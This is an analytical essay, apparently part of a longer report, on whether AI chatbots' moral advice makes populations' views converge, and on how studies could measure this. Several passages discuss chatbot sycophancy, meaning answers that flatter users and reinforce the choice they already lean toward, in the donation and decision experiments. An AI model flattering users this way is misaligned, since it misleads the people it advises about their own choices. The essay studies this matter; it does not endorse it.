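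A chatbot could respect OpenAI's warning and still make its users' views more alike by giving millions of them the same careful answer. Anthropic's wording covers that case but is hard to enforce, because each answer may be balanced on its own and nobody could find the problem by checking one conversation at a time.

### One dilemma under both sets of rules

Suppose a dying man in a country where assisted dying is legal asks his daughter to be with him when he takes a lethal drug. She thinks it may be wrong and asks a chatbot whether to refuse.

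Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on both sides of deep moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer its own opinion. If a user asks for that opinion, Claude may decline while acknowledging that it has one. So Claude would probably ask the woman what troubles her, set out the reasons on each side and help her weigh them, and it could politely decline to give a verdict if she pressed for one.

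OpenAI wants GPT to approach questions objectively unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports that GPT should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. If the woman asked for the Catholic case against assisted dying, GPT would give it, but it should not treat her doubts as a request for permission to refuse. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also wants GPT to raise things a user might later regret overlooking, without treating its guess about what the user will decide as a decision already made. GPT might therefore mention that she will not get a second chance to be there.

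日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), which compares the old and new texts, describes two more rules that would apply. GPT should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and it should encourage users' relationships with the people around them where that fits their goals. GPT might suggest that she talk to her father or a sibling first. Claude could easily say the same, so she would probably get much the same first answer from either chatbot.

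These predictions are uncertain because the published examples are often easier than real dilemmas. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. In one example from the Japanese article, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse wants to order a lava cake, and GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. GPT knows what to check because of the user's earlier request, but the woman has made no such request about her father.

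Someone also has to decide which questions are contested. Anthropic reserves Claude's reticence mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Most respectable people in 1750 would not have considered the slave trade contested. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Critics can use this to object, but people who share a mistaken default have no reason to.

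Written rules are also weak evidence of behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Is it enough to hold back the verdict?

The three neutral thinking partners described earlier had instructions never to recommend anything, but their users' priorities still moved toward personal goals for a short time. A chatbot that gives no verdict still mentions some considerations and leaves out others. OpenAI recognized part of this problem in the February 2025 version of the Spec, which counted selective emphasis and omitted viewpoints as ways of steering a user. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* also quotes the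 Spec's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

But any answer short enough to be readable leaves things out. Suppose ten considerations bear on the woman's choice, including her father's fear of dying alone, her faith, her siblings' feelings and the pressure that legal assisted dying may put on other patients. A reply might cover four. Two replies that each chose four at random would have 1.6 in common on average. If every reply covers the same four, no one in her position will hear about the other six from the AI.

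Choosing considerations at random would make for bad advice, since some matter more than others. It would be better to find out what the user thinks before adding anything. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbot design by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), describes a system by Ye and colleagues that makes users commit to a position before it shows them counterarguments. The woman would then have her own reasons in mind when she read the chatbot's.

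Rules against flattery could increase a chatbot's effect on a population. In the donation experiment, the chatbot's sycophancy reduced the estimated fall in dispersion from 20% to about 3%. If a developer removed the sycophancy, withholding verdicts would have to reduce the chatbot's pull from 0.2 to 0.03 to keep the fall that small. Flattery is a bad way to protect disagreement, but a developer who removes it should expect the chatbot's default view to reach more people unchanged.

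In the October Spec, OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that GPT can adapt to each person's preferences, and it wants GPT to carry over preferences from earlier conversations. These changes could keep people's wording more varied without changing which moral considerations they hear.

### Several advisors in one interface

Ghosh and colleagues propose replacing the single voice with several personas that answer side by side, such as a skeptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) makes a similar proposal for moral education, with several AI conversation partners that each learn from a different wisdom tradition. It argues against a single oracle because building one presumes we already know many things we are still working out.

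Neither proposal comes with a test on users, and there are reasons for caution. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games more than a single agent did. If the personas mostly agree, the user faces a majority instead of one advisor. The personas also typically run on the same model, so a skeptic and a philosopher could overlook the same consideration.

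*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version. Each participant wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one, on questions such as what students should learn at school. Some wrote alone, some had one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and others had both models at once in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

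The researchers had another model list each essay's main points and used embeddings to measure how similar the points were across writers.

| Help with writing | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One general assistant | 0.748 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 |

The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that two assistants preserved more diversity than one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Even the difference between one assistant and none (p = 0.033) would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons. The results come from 247 people. The researchers excluded another 172 who failed an attention check or wrote too little, and they suspect that many of these were bots.

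The design also makes the cause hard to identify. Writers with two assistants had both a second model and specialized roles, so one assistant instructed to raise counterarguments might have done as well. Writers with one assistant were randomly assigned Claude or ChatGPT, so the experiment compared giving people different assistants with giving everyone the same pair.

People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and they found the help less useful. The essays were not about moral dilemmas, so the study gives little evidence about whether two advisors would keep moral views more varied.

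In the pull model, a panel that everyone consults works like one advisor. If users give equal weight to an advisor at −1 and another at +1, the effect is the same as hearing one advisor at 0, and dispersion falls by the same amount. A panel can preserve more variety than one advisor only if it makes people rely less on the advice or they give more weight to the panelists they already agree with.

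### Different advisors for different people

Alternatively, different people could consult different advisors. Suppose people's views on some question follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and each person's view moves 20% of the way toward their advisor's. If everyone consults the same advisor, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 × 2 = 1.60.

Now suppose there are two advisors with defaults of −1 and +1, and a coin toss decides which one each person consults. Each person keeps 0.8 of their own view and adds 0.2 of the advisor's, so the new standard deviation is

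√((0.8 × 2)² + (0.2 × 1)²) = √2.60, or about 1.61.

With two advisors, each person still moves 20% of the way to an advisor, and the difference between the advisors adds back only a little of the lost variety. To keep the standard deviation at 2, the two defaults would have to be 12 points apart, six times the original standard deviation.

Even a very diverse set of advisors would not solve the problem. If each person consulted a different advisor, and the advisors' views were as varied as the population's, random assignment would still reduce the standard deviation of people's views to 1.65, because mixing your own view with a stranger's usually moves you closer to the middle.

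The result changes if people choose the advisor closest to their own view.

| Advisors | Assigned at random | Each person chooses the closer one |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults 2 points apart | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| Defaults 8 points apart | 1.79 | 2.29 |

With defaults 2 points apart, choosing between advisors prevents nearly half of the loss in dispersion. But it also pushes apart some people who nearly agreed. Two people who start at −0.1 and +0.1 and consult different advisors end up at −0.28 and +0.28, nearly three times as far apart. People who choose the same advisor move 20% closer together. With defaults 8 points apart, overall dispersion ends up higher than before anyone asked for advice, because each advisor moves most of its users away from the center.

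Judged by dispersion alone, this would be a success, but it could be bad for moral progress. Each camp would hear fewer objections from its own members, who might also have less in common with anyone in the other camp. Ghosh and colleagues note a similar risk that users who choose their own personas may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable.

### Religious and national models

Some people already consult advisors built for one tradition. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* describes two of them. Magisterium AI gives moral guidance based on papal encyclicals and Catholic doctrine. Rebbe.io answers from rabbinic sources. It will discuss Jewish dietary law in great detail but will not recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would blur the distinction between religious law and personal preference.

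The essay treats these limits as a strength. It argues against imposing one moral code on all AI because a flaw in a shared code could spread through billions of systems. It compares the religious models to professions with different duties. For example, medical ethics requires a doctor to admit an error, while the doctor's lawyer must advise saying nothing.

A religious model could preserve the differences between traditions better than a general chatbot. If the woman with the dying father is Catholic, Magisterium AI would explain her Church's teaching in its own terms. But it could also narrow opinion among Catholics. R Street Institute reports that Magisterium AI always leans toward doctrinal conservatism and declines to speculate even on questions that divide the Church. A priest who knows the family might tell her more about that disagreement. The essay gives no measurements of either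 religious model's effect on its users' views, so the size of this effect is unclear.

National models involve the same trade-off. Suppose two countries of equal size have average views 4 points apart, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each and 2.83 across both. One advisor for everyone would reduce the combined standard deviation by 20%. Separate advisors, each placed at its country's average, would reduce it by only 9%, because the gap between the countries would remain. But the spread inside each country would still fall by 20%.

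Some evidence suggests that a model's origin matters. A study of 19 models by Buyl and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that models reflect the ideology of their creators. The differences may be small on many moral questions, though, since the American and Chinese models Madur compared usually agreed.

Developers could instead build variety into one system. In a design by Feng and colleagues, a general model consults smaller models trained on text from different communities, then summarizes their answers or selects one. Most tests of such systems have used automated scores or expert ratings, which show that a system can produce varied answers but don't show what people do with them. Instructions can also make a single model's answers more varied, as the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" showed.

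Under each of these designs, someone has to decide which traditions to include and who speaks for them. Ghosh and colleagues point out that one constitution or Model Spec gives users all over the world a single set of values, but they ask who would write the documents that might replace it. A government writing its country's version could leave out its critics' views, and a religious authority could leave out those of dissenting members.

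## How a population study could detect moral convergence

Researchers would have to measure the moral views of whole populations to find out whether written rules or a choice of advisors keeps those views varied. Moral views were changing long before people asked chatbots for advice, so researchers would first have to work out how they would have changed without chatbots.

### Values before chatbots

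Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took 40 questions that appeared in every round, rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average for each question. The standard deviation of those averages measures how far apart the countries were on a question.

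Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on tolerance of individual choices. The standard deviation rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality and by 61% for euthanasia. Some gaps grew even though the countries were moving in the same direction. From 2000 to 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

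Neighboring countries became more alike even as the world as a whole diverged. Disagreement within countries grew in some and shrank in others, with no general trend.

The divergence also slowed before ChatGPT existed. In the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the distance did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. If a popular chatbot had appeared in 2008, a researcher who extended the earlier trend would have found countries more alike than expected and might have credited the chatbot. A researcher could also miss a real effect if countries keep diverging now, because they might have diverged faster without chatbots.

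The eighth round of the World Values Survey is dated 2024–2026, which is too late to record what people thought before ChatGPT, but it could be a baseline for measuring later change.

### What happened with television

Researchers have studied a similar claim about television for decades. In the 1970s, three networks supplied most of what Americans watched, and George Gerbner's group argued that heavy viewers came to see the world as the programs portrayed it. In *Violence profile no. 11* (1980), Gerbner, Gross and colleagues compared people who watched less than two hours a day with people who watched more than four.

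One question was whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten, the answer closer to television drama, or one in a hundred. Among people with low incomes, 84% chose one in ten, however much television they watched. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers chose it, but heavy viewers answered almost the same as people with low incomes. Gerbner and colleagues called this blending of groups "mainstreaming".

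In a 1980 US survey, conservatives and liberals who watched a lot of television had more similar views on homosexuality than those who watched little. Among light viewers, 74% of conservatives and 46% of liberals said homosexuality was always wrong, a gap of 28 points. Among heavy viewers, the figures were 86% and 77%, a gap of 9 points. At the time, gay characters were either absent from television or negative stereotypes. *Television Continues to Cultivate Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Chan and Liang, 2023) describes this analysis, which was done by Larry Gross. *Television and the Cultivation of Authoritarianism* (Morgan and Shanahan, 2017), which defends cultivation theory, reports that liberals and conservatives who watch a lot of television also hold more similar views on abortion.

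Critics objected that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many ways, such as age, income and education. In 1980 Paul Hirsch reanalyzed survey data that Gerbner's group had used. The link between viewing and beliefs about city safety disappeared once he adjusted for several of these differences at once, and he called the theory an "unsupported speculation". Gerbner and colleagues themselves said they could not find a control group, because nearly everyone had grown used to the world of television.

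Later work has not settled the argument. Chan and Liang cite a review of 372 studies that found an average correlation of 0.11 between watching television and holding the beliefs it presents, which would account for about 1% of the variation in people's beliefs. Such studies rarely follow individuals over time, so they can't show whether the viewing or the belief came first.

Chan and Liang's analysis of 1,017 Americans in 2022 provides a better clue. By then television usually presented gay people favorably, and the association between viewing and acceptance had changed direction. Conservatives who watched more television were more accepting than conservatives who watched less, while there was no detectable difference among liberals. If television affects opinion, the effect should follow the content of the programs, as the association did here. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers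 found the pattern by trying ten combinations of viewing and personal characteristics for each of two questions.

They also found that heavy viewing went with more acceptance among women but not among men, so the sexes were further apart among heavy viewers. Gerbner's theory can explain this too, as "resonance", a stronger effect on people whose own experience matches what they see on television. The theory can therefore explain either a narrowing or a widening gap after the fact. Researchers who study chatbots could have the same problem unless they decide in advance which results would count against their hypothesis.

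### What to measure

No single number would capture moral homogenization, so a study would need several indicators.

| Indicator | What a change would show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of verdicts on each question | Whether people's judgments are moving closer together | Answers that pile up at one end of the scale have little room to vary |
| Gaps between countries, and spread within each | Whether traditions are merging or each country is becoming more uniform | One can fall while the other rises |
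| Share of people with rare positions | Whether minority views survive | Ordinary samples contain too few of these people |
| Variety of reasons | Whether people who agree still do so on different grounds | Respondents may ask an AI to write their reasons |
| Distance from the models' defaults | Whether people are moving toward positions the models hold | People may move toward a popular position for other reasons |

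Rare positions need a separate study. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the share of people who hold some view, a survey would need about 4,700 people in each group. If one person in 1,000 held the view, detecting a fall by half would require about 47,000 in each group. A study could use far fewer people by recruiting those who already hold the view, for example through churches or campaign groups, and following them. If 90% of those without a chatbot still held it a year later, compared with 80% of those with one, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

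Wise and colleagues concluded from participants' conversations that moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views could become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. If that is right, moderates' opinions could converge while extreme views persist, and the standard deviation might barely change.

The most important measure is how far people's views are from the models' default answers, because it can separate AI's influence from other causes. A war or a court ruling could make people's views converge on any position, but convergence caused by similar chatbots should be toward those chatbots' default answers.

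Suppose people in one country rate the acceptability of euthanasia at 4 out of 10 on average, and the leading models' default is 7. If the models influence opinion, people who start at 2 and people who start at 9 should both move toward 7. Even without any influence, extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer the same question twice, but they move toward the average of 4. The best test questions are therefore those on which the models' default is far from the average opinion.

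The multilingual audit of gpt-4o-mini used World Values Survey questions, so researchers can compare that model's answers with survey trends. If people were moving toward those answers, countries' views on divorce should converge while their views on political violence diverge, a pattern few other explanations would predict. Researchers would have to repeat the audit regularly, since developers can change the model's default answers with an update.

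Evidence that people move toward an AI advisor's views is not enough to establish that they converge with each other. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's agreement with an AI's stance on questions of opinion rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read its response. But the researchers had the AI oppose each person's view in half of the trials, so people who started on opposite sides could read opposite arguments and move toward the AI without moving toward each other.

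Views can also become more alike without moving toward a default. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken the attitudes of 1,968 people. If conversations with AI mainly make people less certain, answers on both sides could drift toward the middle of the scale, whatever the models' own positions.

### How many people a study needs

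It takes many more people to measure a change in spread than most experiments include. Suppose a study compares two groups of n people whose scores roughly follow a bell curve. The standard error of the proportional difference between their standard deviations is about 1 ÷ √n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

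n = (2.8 ÷ ln r)²,

where r is the ratio of the two standard deviations and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5% fall, r is 0.95 and ln r is −0.0513, so each group needs about 3,000 people.

| Fall in standard deviation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| About a third | 50 |
| 20% | 160 |
| 10% | 710 |
| 5% | 3,000 |
| 3% | 8,500 |

The 200-person experiment with neutral chatbots had 50 people in each group, so on a single score like this it could have reliably detected only a fall of about a third or more. The crude estimate from the donation experiment was a fall of about 3%, and detecting that would take 8,500 people per group.

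Inconsistent answers can easily halve the visible effect, which roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If half of the variation in scores comes from people answering the same question differently from day to day, a 5% fall in the spread of their real views will look like a 2.5% fall. Each group would then need about 12,000 people. Averaging each person's answers to several questions about the same subject reduces this noise.

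Surveying the same people before and after helps only if their answers are stable. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.9, a study that compares the change in spread between groups needs about 1,100 people per group to detect a 5% fall in spread. If the correlation is 0.6, it needs about 3,800 per group, which is more than a single survey at the end would need.

Measuring the average opinion can reveal an advisor's influence with fewer people than measuring the spread of opinions. If everyone moves 5% of the way toward a default two standard deviations from the average, the average will shift by 0.1 standard deviations. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect that shift. That would be too few to confirm that the spread had narrowed by 5%, but a study could use the average to find the questions on which people are moving and then recruit more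 people for those.

### Finding a fair comparison

The simplest design is a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly and compares those who use chatbots with those who don't. Its main problem is self-selection, because people who choose to use chatbots may already be changing in a different way from those who don't. If moderates take up chatbots more often than people with strong convictions, users will look more alike than non-users from the start.

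In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how participants talked to a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and what they talked about (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). These differences had no main effect on participants' psychological and social well-being, but those who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. A panel study of moral views would face the same ambiguity if it compared people by how much they chose to use AI advisors.

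Randomly encouraging people to use or avoid chatbots avoids some of this. Researchers could offer a random half of the participants a free subscription and regular reminders, or pay a random half to avoid chatbots for a few months. Because chance decides who gets the offer, the two halves should otherwise be alike. But many people will ignore the offer, which dilutes the effect. Suppose it leads an extra 50% of people to take moral questions to a chatbot, and this narrows the spread of their views by 5%. Across the whole group, the spread would fall by about 2.5%. If the offer persuaded only 20%, the spread would fall by about 1%, and the study would need about 78,000 people in each group to detect it.

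Daily reminders and a fixed task could raise participation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. Some talked about personal topics, some about non-personal topics and some about anything they liked. A moral study could include a similar non-personal group to control for time spent with a chatbot. According to the paper's full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen, so assigned and voluntary use may differ in some effects but not others. A trial of assigned use would not show exactly what happens to people who seek out moral advice.

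Paying people to stop using chatbots has a different weakness. If a year of advice has permanently changed someone's views, a month without it will not reveal the change.

The most direct test of whether defaults matter is to assign people at random to models with different defaults. On a question where one model approves and the other disapproves, each group should move toward its own model's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which each participant made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The experiment also randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. A moral version could vary both the chatbot's default and its sycophancy, which are separate influences in the small model of pull.

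Researchers would have difficulty finding models that differ enough in their moral verdicts. In Madur's audit, five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. Researchers could instruct a model to hold an unusual position, but then they would no longer be testing an ordinary product. The study would also need a group without AI, to reveal any shift that both AI-using groups share.

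### Bans, outages and late arrivals

Sometimes access to an AI advisor changes for reasons unrelated to people's moral views. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in the country until April 28. Researchers could compare changes in Italians' moral views over those weeks with changes in similar countries.

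Italy's ChatGPT ban is unlikely to reveal much about morals. It lasted four weeks and came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people probably relied on it for moral advice. Some Italians also got around the ban. To measure its effect, researchers would have needed to survey people on the same moral questions just before and during it. An outage of a few hours could still show whether people judge a dilemma differently when they can't consult their usual chatbot.

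A staggered launch allows a longer comparison. The US government issued no new television station licenses for four years until 1952, so some areas got their first station long after others. Political scientists have used this uneven spread to study elections. Gerbner's group ran its surveys too late for such a comparison, when nearly everyone had a television. The opportunity is shrinking for chatbots too, but new features still reach some countries before others, as the petition-writing tool on Change.org did.

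Companies and regulators choose where a feature arrives first, so early and late countries may differ in ways that bias the comparison. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement rose inside some countries and fell inside others, so relying on one comparison country is risky. Model updates offer another natural experiment. The analysis of chat records used them, but a moral study would need to survey users' verdicts before and after each update.

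### Influence on people who never ask

Non-users also hear moral arguments from friends who use chatbots and read text that a chatbot helped to write. This spillover makes the comparison group more like the users. If non-users picked up half of the effect, a 5% fall among users would look like a fall of about 2.5%. If they picked up all of it, the whole population could converge while a comparison of users and non-users showed no difference. Gerbner's group had the same problem in studying television.

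Researchers could randomize towns as well as people, offering AI subscriptions to nobody in some towns, a quarter of residents in others and three-quarters in the rest. They would then compare residents who received no offer across towns. If their views converged most in the towns with the most offers, the effect would be spreading beyond the people offered subscriptions. The study would need many towns, because a local event could change opinion throughout any one of them.

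Participants may also use other chatbots during a trial. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, asked participants how often they used AI and repeated its analyses adjusting for their answers. None of the differences between its experimental groups gained or lost significance at the 5% level. This check is useful, but it relies on self-reports and can't detect influence that reaches participants through friends.

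### When an AI fills in the survey

AI-written answers could make a population appear to converge when nobody had changed their mind. One trial in the American Economic Association's registry of experiments (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) collected 1,800 responses. The researchers removed 11% of them, leaving 1,598, for failing attention checks or checks for ChatGPT use, but the total does not separate the two reasons.

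If an AI wrote 10% of the answers and always chose the average score, the standard deviation would fall by about 5%, which a study with 3,000 people in each group could detect. If the AI's answer were more than about one standard deviation from the average, the false answers would increase the spread. In both cases, more answers would match the model's default, so the share of matching answers, the indicator that best identifies AI as the cause, is also easy to contaminate.

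Face-to-face or telephone interviews would prevent most respondents from using AI to answer, but they cost more. A study could interview a random part of its sample in person and check whether the online answers were closer to the models' defaults. Deleting suspicious answers is risky, because people who write in a polished style might really hold the views they report. Respondents are especially likely to use AI when they have to write out their reasons, so researchers who want to know which considerations people can think of unaided might have to ask them aloud.

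### Deciding in advance what would count

Before collecting data, researchers would need to publish the questions, the models' defaults, the smallest change they consider important, and the comparison they will make. The table applies to a randomized study in which one group has no chatbot.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Spread falls more in the chatbot groups, people move toward their assigned model's default, and both effects last for months | Strong evidence that AI advice homogenizes moral views |
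| The average moves toward the default, but the spread does not change | Influence through a common shift, and evidence against homogenization if the estimate is precise |
| Spread falls more in the chatbot groups, but toward the middle of the scale | Homogenization that the models' defaults do not explain |
| Spread falls equally in all groups | Another cause, or spillover |
| Spread does not fall, and the margin of error rules out the smallest important change | Evidence against an effect of that size |
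| Spread does not fall, but the margin of error is wide | Inconclusive |

With 3,000 people in each group, an estimate of no change would have a margin of error of about 3.6% either way, so it would be evidence against a 5% fall but not a 3% one. It would also provide little information about rare positions.

A follow-up after several months would be essential, because the shift seen in the experiment with neutral chatbots had mostly disappeared by the next task. Researchers would also need to limit how many questions they test, or require stronger evidence for each. If they tested 40 questions and there was no real effect, about two would appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

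Many of the long trials of chatbot use now appearing concern people's relationship with the chatbot. The planned outcomes in *Tailored to you*, for example, included closeness, over-reliance and comfort asking for advice. A proposed six-month field experiment, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, is closer to a test of moral convergence. It would compare people who use AI however they like with people whose chatbot is instructed to give balanced perspectives.

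The proposal makes two opposing predictions. Talking through an issue with AI could moderate people's attitudes, or a sycophantic chatbot could strengthen them by reflecting them back. The main question is which way political attitudes move on average, but the two effects could cancel out. Also reporting the spread of attitudes would help distinguish the effects, since moderation should narrow the spread and reinforcement should preserve or widen it.
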